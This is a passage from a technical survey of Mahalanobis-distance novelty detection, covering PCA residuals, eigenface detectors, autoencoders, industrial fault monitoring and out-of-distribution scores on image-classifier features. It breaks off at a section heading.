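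The mean of the discarded eigenvalues, $\rho$, is then unknown too. Moghaddam and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the available eigenvalues, extending it to the missing ones and averaging the extrapolated values. The result depends heavily on the curve. With ten of 10,000 directions kept, eigenvalues that fall as $1/i$ give a $\rho$ more than eleven times as large as eigenvalues that start at the same value and fall as $1/i^{1.5}$.

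### What a single ρ costs

If we restore the original plate's fourth direction, with variance 0.0001, and discard the third and fourth directions, the estimate divides by the mean of 0.01 and 0.0001, which is 0.00505. The shift of 0.05 along the fourth direction scores 25 in the full distance but only 0.0025/0.00505, or about 0.5, in the estimate. Familiar inputs average 4, so the shifted input looks more ordinary than most of them.

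The divergence formula shows when this loss is large. At the best $\rho$ it reduces to

$$J_{\min}=\frac{d-k}{2}\,\ln\frac{\rho}{g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the discarded eigenvalues. This is zero only if all of them are equal. For 0.01 and 0.0001 it is 1.62, which means that the estimated density of a familiar input is typically about a fifth of the true density.

A larger $k$ reduces the loss. Moving the third direction into the principal subspace leaves only one discarded direction and makes the estimate exact again, but the detector then has to rely on one more small eigenvalue. The best $k$ therefore depends on the amount of training data.

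Jiang and colleagues also object that the discarded eigenvalues are badly estimated, so their average may be a poor scale for the residual relative to the principal directions. They replace the small, unreliable eigenvalues with a smooth falling curve fitted to the reliable ones, so each of the corresponding directions gets its own weight. Only the directions in which the training images do not vary at all share a single constant. A single $\rho$ could worsen detection for the photographs of manufactured goods, where Rippel and colleagues found nearly all the useful signal in the directions of least variance.

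### Tests on eyes and faces

Moghaddam and Pentland tested three detectors for finding the left eye in about 7,000 police-style portraits. The first summed the squared pixel differences between each window and the average eye. The second used only the residual, and the third used the full likelihood estimate; both used a five-dimensional principal subspace. The likelihood detector had the best trade-off between detections and false alarms and reached the highest detection rate, 95%. At that rate, it gave nearly 100 times fewer false alarms than the average-eye detector. They don't give the same figure for the likelihood against the residual alone, so this result doesn't show how much adding the in-subspace distance reduced false alarms.

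They also ran the likelihood detector, with ten dimensions, on 2,000 photographs from FERET, a US Army collection of faces. It found 97% of the faces, even though hairstyles varied and some people wore sunglasses. But every photograph contained a face, and the search picks the most likely position and size in each one, so the result shows how well the detector locates a face but not how often it would accept a photograph without one.

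*Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (Sung and Poggio, 1994), from another MIT laboratory, gives a better comparison of the two distances. It computed the same distances but combined them with a small neural network instead of a formula. Sung and Poggio fitted six Gaussian clusters to faces and six to face-like patterns that were not faces, then measured both distances from each window to each cluster. They trained the network on 47,316 examples of faces and non-faces to classify each window from the resulting 24 numbers. They then retrained it with only one distance per cluster. The table shows the results on 23 mostly cluttered pictures containing 149 faces.

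| Distance to each cluster | Faces found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both, kept separate | 79.9% | 5 |
| In-subspace distance only | 85.1% | 114 |
| Residual only | 65.1% | 5 |
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 42.6% | 5 |

The in-subspace distance detected the most faces but raised over 20 times as many false alarms as any other version. The other three versions raised five each, so their detection rates can be compared directly. Of these, the full distance detected the fewest faces. Using both distances may have helped partly because it gave the network twice as many inputs. That can't explain why the residual beat the full distance, since each supplied one number per cluster. The residual did so without using the 75 directions in which the cluster varies most.

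Sung and Poggio attribute the failure of the full distance mainly to too little data. Each window had 283 usable pixels, so a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has 40,469 parameters, but each face cluster had fewer than 700 examples on average. Most of these examples were rotated or mirrored copies of 1,067 original faces. The clusters may also not have been truly Gaussian, in which case two numbers describe a window's position better than one.

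The network also needed the six non-face clusters, which represent patterns to reject. Without them, the version with both distances found only 60.9% of the faces and raised 41 false alarms. With 12 face clusters and no non-face clusters, it found 69.6% but raised 74 false alarms. Many background patterns resemble faces closely enough to lie near the face clusters, so distances to those clusters alone did not separate them well from faces.

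### Several clusters in one subspace

A single Gaussian is a poor model of faces seen from several angles, or of hands making different gestures, because the training images form separate clusters. Moghaddam and Pentland keep one principal subspace for all of them and replace the Gaussian inside it with a mixture:

$$P(y)=\sum_{j}\pi_j\,g(y;m_j,S_j).$$

Here $y$ is the vector of the first $k$ coordinates, $g$ is a Gaussian density with mean $m_j$ and covariance $S_j$, and $\pi_j$ is the cluster's share of the data. The in-subspace distance becomes $-\ln P(y)$, and the score for a window is

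$$-\ln P(y)+\frac{Q}{2\rho}.$$

For the sensor with modes at −5 and +5, a reading of 0 looked ordinary under a single Gaussian. With a two-part mixture, $-\ln P$ is 13.4 at 0 and 1.6 at the centre of either mode.

To detect hands, Moghaddam and Pentland used blurred outlines instead of brightness, since hands have little texture. They fitted a mixture of five Gaussians in ten dimensions to the first half of a 375-frame video of gestures, then tested the detector on hands from the second half, pasted into a cluttered, noisy scene. At a detection rate of 85%, it averaged one false alarm per frame, compared with about ten for a template of the average hand. They did not compare the mixture with a single Gaussian, so it is unknown how much the mixture itself helped.

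The mixture score also has to assume that the residual is independent of the coordinates inside the subspace. The single Gaussian needed no such extra assumption, but with a mixture the residual can be uncorrelated with those coordinates and still depend on them. The residual must be Gaussian and have the same spread in every cluster. Moghaddam and Pentland note that this holds if the residual is pure measurement noise, such as camera noise.

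A shared $\rho$ fails if one cluster has more fine detail outside the subspace than another. Such differences may be large. Liu and Liu fitted a separate PCA model to each mode of an air-conditioning plant, and the residual limit was nine times as high in one mode as in another. Suppose the only discarded direction has a variance of 0.01 in one cluster and 0.001 in a second, equally large cluster. The shared $\rho$ is their average, 0.0055. A deviation of 0.1 from the second cluster along that direction should add 10 to the squared distance but adds only 1.8, so a novel input there can pass unnoticed. Sung and Poggio avoided this by giving each cluster its own principal directions and residual, but they then had to estimate each cluster's eigenvalues from only a fraction of the training images.

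## Autoencoders with a distance test added

Weighted sums of eigenfaces form a flat subspace. An autoencoder is a neural network that can reproduce patterns on a curved surface. Its encoder, $E$, compresses an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder, $D$, reconstructs the input from the code. Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared residual, $\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$, on the training data. The feature vector is usually still the input itself, either pixels or sensor readings.

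An autoencoder without nonlinear functions is equivalent to PCA. *Neural Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (Zhao, 2017) cites a proof by Baldi and Hornik that the best linear autoencoder with a code of $k$ numbers projects the input onto the first $k$ principal directions. The autoencoder's squared residual is then Q, and the squared Mahalanobis distance between its code and the mean training code is T².

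Many detectors based on nonlinear autoencoders use only the reconstruction error, on the assumption that a network trained on familiar inputs will reconstruct novel ones poorly.

### Novel inputs that the decoder rebuilds well

This assumption can fail even for handwritten digits, as Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) showed in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained an autoencoder with a code of 16 numbers on the zeros in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its reconstruction error on some images of other digits was lower than on at least 48% of the test zeros. An error limit low enough to reject those images would also reject about half of the zeros.

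Denouden and colleagues suggest that such images lie near the surface formed by the decoder's possible outputs, but far from the part of that surface where the training images lie. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give a simple example in which both coordinates of every training point are equal. The encoder can add the two coordinates, and the decoder can return half the sum for each. Suppose the training points are spread evenly from (1, 1) to (3, 3), so their codes have a mean of 4 and a variance of 1.33. The point (100, 100) has a code of 200, and the decoder rebuilds it perfectly, but its squared code distance is about 29,000. The point (100, −96) has a code equal to the mean, so its code distance is zero, but the decoder returns (2, 2) and leaves a large residual. Adding a ReLU, a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged,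 does not change the result for either point.

A longer code doesn't solve the problem, because a network can copy any input if the code is as long as the input. A model trained very broadly can have a similar weakness. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) used Cosmos, a video model originally trained for reconstruction, and found that reconstruction error was one of the worst signals, even on videos of failures. The Mahalanobis distance of the code detected every novel case but tended to overfit the calibration data.

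Denouden and colleagues therefore add the code distance to the reconstruction error:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac{D_M(E(x))}{s_M}+\frac{\ell(x)}{s_\ell}.$$

Here $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the code (not squared), $\ell$ is the reconstruction error, and $s_M$ and $s_\ell$ are their standard deviations on held-out familiar images. Dividing each term by its standard deviation prevents either from dominating, and the score needs no novel examples.

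### Results on handwritten digits

Denouden and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each MNIST digit, treating the other nine digits as novel. They tried ten code lengths from 2 to 798 numbers; each image has 784 pixels. At the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score had the higher AUROC on eight of the ten digits. The average rose only from 91.7% to 92.8%, largely because the AUROC for fives fell from 92.0% to 80.2%. When each score uses its own best code length, the average is 91.7% for reconstruction error and 96.1% for the combined score, though choosing the length from test results inflates both averages.

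The effect of code length is clearest in the AUROC for twos:

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 82.7% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 69.6% | 93.7% |
| 256 | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| 798 | 65.2% | 59.9% |

For codes of up to 64 numbers, the code distance more than makes up for the weakening residual. It helps less with larger codes, and at 798 numbers it makes detection worse. Poor covariance estimates are a likely reason, since a code of 798 numbers has 318,801 variances and covariances to estimate, and each digit had only about 5,000 training images.

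The paper also reports the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which was lower for the same eight digits. Judging by the precision figures beside it, this is the share of familiar digits rejected at a threshold that detects 95% of the novel ones, so it differs from FPR95.

MNIST is an easy test, and the code distance can also miss novel inputs. Bouman and Heskes warn that such inputs can have codes close to those of familiar ones, as the input (100, −96) does. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using $\beta$-VAE* (2026) found that reconstruction error and a nearest-neighbour distance between codes complemented each other for some samples of network traffic.

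### What a curved reconstruction changes

Moghaddam and Pentland's Gaussian likelihood relies on the residual being perpendicular to the principal subspace and independent of the coordinates inside it. A nonlinear autoencoder guarantees neither property. Its reconstruction need not be the closest point to the input on the surface of decoder outputs, so the residual can point partly along that surface. The code may also be far from Gaussian, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

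Training to minimise reconstruction error does not determine the code's distribution. Suppose an autoencoder's code is a single number, $h$, with a standard Gaussian distribution. If the encoder outputs $h^3$ instead and the decoder first takes the cube root, every reconstruction and residual stays the same. But the variance of the code rises from 1 to 15, so the squared code distance changes from $h^2$ to $h^6/15$. For an input with $h=4$, the squared distance rises from 16 to 273. The chi-squared limit of 6.63, which should reject 1% of familiar inputs, now rejects about 3%.

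Estimating the limit from data would correct the false-alarm rate here, because the order of the inputs hasn't changed. When the code has more than one number, the order can change. If only the first of two independent numbers is cubed, the squared distance of (1.5, 0) falls from 2.25 to 0.76, while that of (0, 1.2) stays at 1.44. Turning the code distance into a likelihood for the input would also require correcting for how much the decoder stretches each part of the code, which the sum of the two scores doesn't do.

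A variational autoencoder is trained with a penalty that pushes its codes towards a standard Gaussian. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses one with a three-number code to monitor beam profiles as the magnets drift. It assumes that the codes have mean zero, unit variances and no covariance, so the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance from the origin. The penalty encourages this distribution but does not guarantee it. The paper's more general method avoids the assumption by estimating the mean and covariance from the training codes.

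The squared residual also has a scaling problem. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained autoencoders on features that a pre-trained network computed for medical images. In one dataset, less than a third of the directions held over 90% of the variance in the residuals of familiar images, and novel images stood out more in the remaining directions. Replacing the squared residual with the full Mahalanobis distance of the residual vector raised the average AUROC from 81.6% to 86.0%. However, an ordinary PCA residual reached 85.0%, so most of the improvement only made up for what the nonlinear autoencoder had lost relative to PCA.

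### Limits from a density estimate

Without a reliable formula for the limits, Zhao estimates the distribution of each statistic by kernel density estimation. The method places a narrow bell curve on each of the $N$ training values $t_i$ and averages the curves:

$$\hat p(t)=\frac{1}{Nh\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t_i)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of each curve. A 1% limit $L$ leaves 1% of the area above it:

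$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\left(\frac{L-t_i}{h}\right)=0.99,$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $u$. With a tiny bandwidth, this gives almost the same limit as sorting the training values. A larger one smooths out irregularities in a small sample. The calculation is done once for T² and once for Q.

Zhao's own method, neural component analysis, is meant to restore some of the structure of PCA. It combines a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder that has orthogonal directions. Training starts from the PCA directions, then alternates between improving the encoder and recalculating the decoder. But for any fixed decoder of this kind, the ordinary linear projection gives the code with the least error, so a perfectly trained encoder would lead back to PCA. Zhao's results differ from those of PCA, so the encoder must not have reached this solution.

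Zhao tested the methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, with limits based on 500 normal observations. The PCA residual raised false alarms on 11% to 31% of the normal observations in the test runs, while T² raised them on at most 7%. Zhao blames the linear decomposition. Setting the limits on the same observations used to fit the model may also have contributed, and density estimation doesn't correct for this reuse.

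When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water changed suddenly, the residual of an ordinary autoencoder missed 96.3% of the faulty observations and raised no false alarms. The residual from neural component analysis missed only 5.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. PCA's residual missed none, but its false-alarm rate was 24.4%. On the D feed fault, which the ordinary control charts had also failed to detect, both neural methods missed over 96% of the faulty observations with either test.

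Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection*, also set their limits by density estimation, at 99%. Their encoder replaces the fixed kernel of kernel PCA with a learned transformation that turns 33 sensor readings into 33 nonlinear features. A PCA step reduces these features to a code of 30 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the readings from the code. T² measures the code and Q measures the error in the rebuilt readings, so the two statistics are no longer parts of the same squared length.

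Ren and colleagues combine the statistics by turning each into an approximate probability of a fault. For a statistic $S$ with limit $L$, this is

$$p_S=\frac{0.01\,e^{-L/S}}{0.01\,e^{-L/S}+0.99\,e^{-S/L}}.$$

They average the two probabilities with weights $e^{-L/S}$ and raise an alarm if the average exceeds 1%. A statistic at its limit has a probability of 1%, and one far below its limit gets almost no weight. The rule therefore treats both earlier examples differently from Yue and Qin's combined index. An observation at 80% of each limit has a probability of 0.6% and passes. One with T² at 1.2 times its limit and Q at a tenth of its limit has a probability of 1.4% and triggers an alarm.

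Across 18 Tennessee Eastman faults, this method detected 93.8% of faulty observations on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. An ordinary autoencoder with the same combination rule detected 93.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. The averages exclude three faults that every method failed to detect, including the one in the D feed. Ren and colleagues repeated the neural network tests 50 times to measure the effect of random starting values. On the cooling-water fault, the ordinary autoencoder's code distance detected 99.5% of faulty observations on average, and its residual detected 61.8%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs.

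### A joint score for injection moulding

Injection moulding machines press molten plastic into a mould, and sensors in the mould record a curve for every part. *MouldIt* (Ayad, 2026) uses a variational autoencoder to compress each curve into a code of 32 numbers. The network also learns to classify each production cycle as good or as one of several known faults. For novelty detection, only a fault absent from training counts as novel.

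Ayad fits one Gaussian to the training codes of each class, pulling its covariance towards a spherical one as Rippel and colleagues did. Let $M_q(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the code of cycle $x$ to class $q$, and $\eta_q$ the 95th percentile of this distance on held-out cycles of that class. Let $R(x)$ be the squared residual and $\eta_R$ its 95th percentile on all held-out familiar cycles. The novelty score is

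$$N(x)=\max\left(\min_q\frac{M_q(x)}{\eta_q},\;\frac{R(x)}{\eta_R}\right).$$

The minimum selects the nearest class, measured in units of that class's own spread. The maximum is large if either the cycle's code or its residual is unusual. The final limit is the 95th percentile of $N$ on the held-out cycles, which sets the joint false-alarm rate at about 5% without assuming that the two tests are independent.

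Ayad compared the autoencoder with the same joint score computed from 32 principal components, leaving out each fault in turn as the novel one. With pressure curves only and a dataset of 16,000 cycles, the autoencoder detected 80.6% of the novel faults and PCA 73.5%, with AUROCs of 93.7% and 92.1%. PCA had the higher AUROC on datasets of fewer than 1,000 cycles. When Ayad added a temperature sensor and two ultrasound sensors, the autoencoder detected every novel fault at 16,000 cycles and PCA 97.8%.

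Using only pressure data, both methods caught every cycle of two of the five faults. The table shows which test caught the others. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Novel fault | Method | Distance only | Residual only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drift | Autoencoder | 28% | 10% | 4% | 42% |
| | PCA | 19% | 3% | 17% | 39% |
| Second pressure rise | Autoencoder | 0% | 64% | 27% | 92% |
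| | PCA | 0% | 68% | 27% | 95% |
| Too little or too much pressure | Autoencoder | 29% | 1% | 40% | 69% |
| | PCA | 33% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The autoencoder's lead comes entirely from the last fault; on the other four, both methods average 83.5%. The last fault scales the pressure curve up or down, a change that the principal components can reproduce almost perfectly. PCA therefore rebuilt the faulty cycles even better than familiar ones, and its residual alone had an AUROC of 41.0%, worse than chance. The autoencoder rebuilt them less accurately, and its residual had an AUROC of 80.6%.

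The residual is still needed to detect the second pressure rise, a bump in the curve while the part cools. On average, the encoder placed 67% of these cycles inside the 95% boundary of the good parts, and nearly all detections depended on the residual. Machine drift lowers the pressure slightly and adds noise, so most of its cycles passed both tests.

The code distance became more useful as the training set grew. With a dataset of 200 pressure curves, 88% of the novel cycles lay inside the boundary of a known class, compared with 33% with a dataset of 16,000. Learning to classify the known faults may have helped separate the codes, but Ayad didn't train a version without the class labels to check. All the cycles are synthetic variations of one real cycle, and Ayad chose the fault sizes, so the detection rates may not carry over to a real production line.

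Some of the classes don't fit a single Gaussian either. The fault that scales the pressure has two separate forms, too low and too high. When this fault is one of the known classes, a novel fault whose code falls between the codes for those two forms can look familiar, like the reading of 0 from the sensor with two modes.

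## Image classifiers with one Gaussian per class

Ayad's method needs a specially trained autoencoder. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distances between the features of trained image classifiers, with no further training. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called this method the new standard and argued that its inventors were wrong about why it works.

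### Class means and a shared covariance

The method starts by running the training images through the classifier and averaging the feature vectors of each class $c$ to get a class mean, $\mu_c$. It then subtracts from every feature vector the mean of its own class and computes a single covariance matrix from all the differences:

$$\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

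This is the shared covariance. The novelty score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class:

$$M_{\min}^2(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and one of the networks has 512 features, so a covariance matrix fitted to a single class would have no inverse. The shared matrix is fitted to all 50,000 images.

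Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x M_{\min}^2(x)\right).$$

Lee and colleagues shift every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever brings the features closer to the nearest class. For a small $\varepsilon$, the squared distance falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The shift therefore helps detect novel images only if the distance falls further for familiar images than for novel ones, and they found by experiment that it does help.

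The second refinement repeats the calculation at several layers, each with its own means and covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for every channel, so the method averages each grid to get one feature per channel. Logistic regression chooses the weights that best separate a sample of familiar images from a sample of novel ones.

### The results and their dependence on tuning

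Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers). The novel images came from the other collections, from TinyImageNet (photographs of 200 kinds of object) and from LSUN (photographs of scenes). The table shows what each refinement contributed for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
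|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top class | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Distance, penultimate layer | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Distance with input change | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Distance with all layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Distance with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beat the confidence baseline but not ODIN, which also changes the input. With both refinements, the distance beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, familiar images and novel images. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, FPR95 was 8.6% with the refined distance and 58.8% with ODIN.

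These results depended on seeing novel images in advance, because Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 novel ones from the same collection they then tested. Such novel images are often unavailable, so they repeated the experiments, tuning instead on adversarial images, which are familiar images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC then fell from 98.4% to 84.4%. They wrote that the distance tuned this way still outperformed ODIN tuned on real novel images, which is true of most of the 18 combinations but not this one, where ODIN reached 93.9%.

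Kamoi and Kobayashi tried another substitute, tuning the detector on images of house numbers and testing it on other novel images. For the same ResNet, the AUROC was 58.4% on TinyImageNet and 43.4% on LSUN, compared with 98.2% on each when the tuning images came from the test collection. Weights tuned on one kind of novel image can therefore perform worse than chance on another. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, left the layer weights out of their comparison to keep it fair, because choosing the weights requires known novel examples and their method uses none.

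The method also detected adversarial images. Against a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it had an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector. Tuning the method on a much simpler attack lowered its AUROC only to 93.9%.

### Gaussian classes imply softmax, but softmax does not imply Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues justified the distance by a link between Gaussians and the softmax function, which turns logits into class probabilities. Suppose that class $c$ accounts for a share $\pi_c$ of familiar inputs, and that its features are Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$. Writing $M_c^2$ for the squared distance to class $c$, Bayes' rule gives

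$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\pi_c\,e^{-M_c^2/2}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,e^{-M_k^2/2}},\qquad M_c^2=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

Because the classes share $\Sigma$, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{w_c^\top z+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k^\top z+b_k}},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\ln\pi_c ,$$

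which is what the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes.

The class probabilities are a poor guide to novelty because that term cancels. For a single feature $z$ and two equally common classes with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, the probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-2z})$. At $z=10$ this probability is almost 1, although the squared distance to the nearest class mean is 81.

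Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. But the derivation doesn't run backwards. Take any non-negative function $h(z)$ and let the class densities be

$$p(z\mid c)=\frac{h(z)\,e^{w_c^\top z}}{Z_c},$$

where $Z_c$ makes the total probability 1. In Bayes' rule $h(z)$ cancels, and the class probabilities are again a softmax with weights $w_c$. The Gaussian is the special case $h(z)=e^{-z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z/2}$. *Variational Classification* (2023) makes the same point: the softmax layer applies Bayes' rule for a whole family of distributions, and the actual features may not follow the assumed one.

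For instance, suppose a single feature $z$ is either +1 or −1. It is +1 for 90% of inputs in the first class and −1 for 90% in the second. If the classes are equally common, the probability of the first class is $1/(1+9^{-z})$, which the softmax classifier matches exactly. The class means are ±0.8 and the shared variance is 0.36, so every familiar input has a squared distance of 0.11 from the nearest mean. A novel input with $z = 0.8$ has a distance of zero and therefore appears more familiar than any of them, even though no familiar input has that value.

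Training doesn't push the features towards Gaussians either. *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (2018) points out that a feature vector can lie far from its class mean and still get the right label if the other means are further away. The paper adds a separate penalty to make the features fit a Gaussian mixture. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the best features for classification and for density estimation coincide only when the classes are perfectly separated. Also, with ten classes, the probabilities depend only on the differences between ten logits, so they depend on at most nine directions in the feature space. In a network with 512 features, the distribution along the other 503 could take any shape without changing a prediction.

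As evidence for their assumption, Lee and colleagues showed that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as using the softmax classifier. This shows that the two methods draw similar boundaries between classes, but it is weak evidence of how features spread within a class, which a novelty score depends on.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested the shared-covariance assumption on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated a covariance matrix for each class from a vision transformer's features and measured how much the matrices differed. The differences were systematically larger than in simulated data where all classes had the same true covariance. A class with above-average variance in one direction also tended to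 have it in most others.

A shared covariance matrix is too loose for compact classes and too strict for spread-out ones. If two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9, the shared variance is 5. An input four standard deviations from the compact class's mean then scores 3.2 instead of 16, which falls below the 1% limit of 6.63, so it is accepted. An input two standard deviations from the other class's mean scores 7.2 instead of 4 and is rejected.

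Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to make its classes more compact by penalising the distance between each image's features and its class centre. Accuracy improved, but the average AUROC of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. The difference may be due to chance, since the version with the higher average scored only 92.1% in its worst training run.

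### When the nearest class gives the best ranking

If the distributions of familiar and novel features were known, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, which is the density of novel features at $z$ divided by the density of familiar features there. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more novel inputs at any false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio therefore also has the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

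For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the density of familiar inputs satisfies

$$-2\ln p_{\text{fam}}(z)=\text{constant}-2\ln\sum_c\pi_c\,e^{-M_c^2/2}.$$

Now suppose that all $C$ classes are equally common and one term of the sum is much larger than the rest. The sum is then close to $e^{-M_{\min}^2/2}/C$, and the right-hand side becomes $M_{\min}^2$ plus a constant. If novel inputs are also spread evenly over the region of interest, their density is constant too, and

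$$2\ln\frac{p_{\text{nov}}(z)}{p_{\text{fam}}(z)}\approx M_{\min}^2(z)+\text{constant}.$$

The distance to the nearest class then ranks inputs almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does.

This equivalence does not hold exactly where classes overlap, although Ray presents it as exact. In the earlier example of two classes with means of −1 and +1, the point 0 has a squared distance of 1 from both means, and the point 1.9 has a squared distance of 0.81 from the nearer one, so the distance ranks 0 as more novel. But the density of familiar inputs is 1.8 times as high at 0 as at 1.9, because both classes contribute to the density at 0. With equally common classes, the error in the squared distance can be as large as $2\ln C$, which is 4.6 for ten classes and 13.8 for 1,000. Linderman and colleagues find a similar gap, which they note appears only when several classes fit an input almost equally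 well.

When class sizes are unequal, the distance needs a correction because the density depends on $M_c^2-2\ln\pi_c$ instead of $M_c^2$. If one class supplies 99% of familiar inputs and another 1%, an input at the centre of the rare class has the same density as one at a squared distance of 9.2 from the common class. Without the correction, the first input looks perfectly ordinary and the second clearly unusual.

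The assumption about novel inputs is the hardest to defend. *FLatS* (2023) gives a toy example in which familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian, and novel inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. At zero, the novel density is ten times the familiar one, so an input there is probably novel. Yet the Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the most familiar input possible, and its AUROC in this example is 6%.

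Near-novel inputs can mildly violate the assumption that novel inputs are evenly spread, because their features tend to gather close to the training classes. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the choice of features, since inputs that are uniform in $z$ are not uniform in $z^3$. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that thresholding the familiar density gives the best AUROC in a feature space where novel inputs are uniform, but one can't tell in advance whether a given network provides such a space. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) recommends the full likelihood ratio but notes that the novel density is hard to obtain. The relative Mahalanobis distance, covered in the next section, replaces the novel density with a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

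### Dropping the class means

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the method worked for the stated reason, because its assumption was implausible. They trained a classifier with only two features on handwritten digits and plotted the features. Each class formed a streak pointing away from the origin, so no single covariance matrix could describe them all. They suspected that the distance works in larger networks because of directions that the classifier hardly uses.

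To test this, they applied PCA to the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier given all the principal components was right 94.1% of the time, and so was one given only the first nine. One given only the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using different sets of components, with images of house numbers as the novel inputs.

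| Distance from | Directions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Nearest class mean | 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Nearest class mean | 10–512 | 94.05% |
| Overall mean | All 512 | 93.92% |
| Overall mean | 10–512 | 93.94% |

The second row is an in-subspace distance. The third row is a distance over the directions a residual test would use, but with each squared deviation divided by the eigenvalue for its direction. These directions held only about 30% of the variance around the class means, yet the distance over them detected the house numbers as well as the full distance did.

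Dropping the class means also made little difference. For the fourth row, Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the labels and fitted one Gaussian to the whole training set. With the input change and layer weights, this version scored within 0.8 percentage points of the original on all 18 combinations that Lee and colleagues used, as long as the tuning images came from the test collection.

The two versions agree closely because ten class means differ along at most nine directions. If we rescale the features so that the shared covariance becomes spherical, every class mean equals the overall mean along the remaining 503 directions, and the variances along those directions are the same with or without labels. So 503 of the 512 terms in the two distances are identical.

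Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the distance works mainly because novel images vary more than familiar ones along directions of low variance, which have little to do with classification. They expected the distance to complement ODIN, which relies on the class probabilities. Adding ODIN's score often helped. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a detector tuned on house numbers, it raised the AUROC on LSUN from 93.0% to 99.4%. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN fell from 76.7% to 56.4%.

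Their choice of novel images limits the conclusion. House numbers look nothing like the objects in CIFAR-10, and the photographs from TinyImageNet and LSUN had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave traces that a detector can pick up. Near-novel images could differ from the training images mainly in the nine directions that separate the classes. The full distance gives every direction equal weight, so variation in the other 503 could easily hide such a difference.

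### Too few images for the number of features

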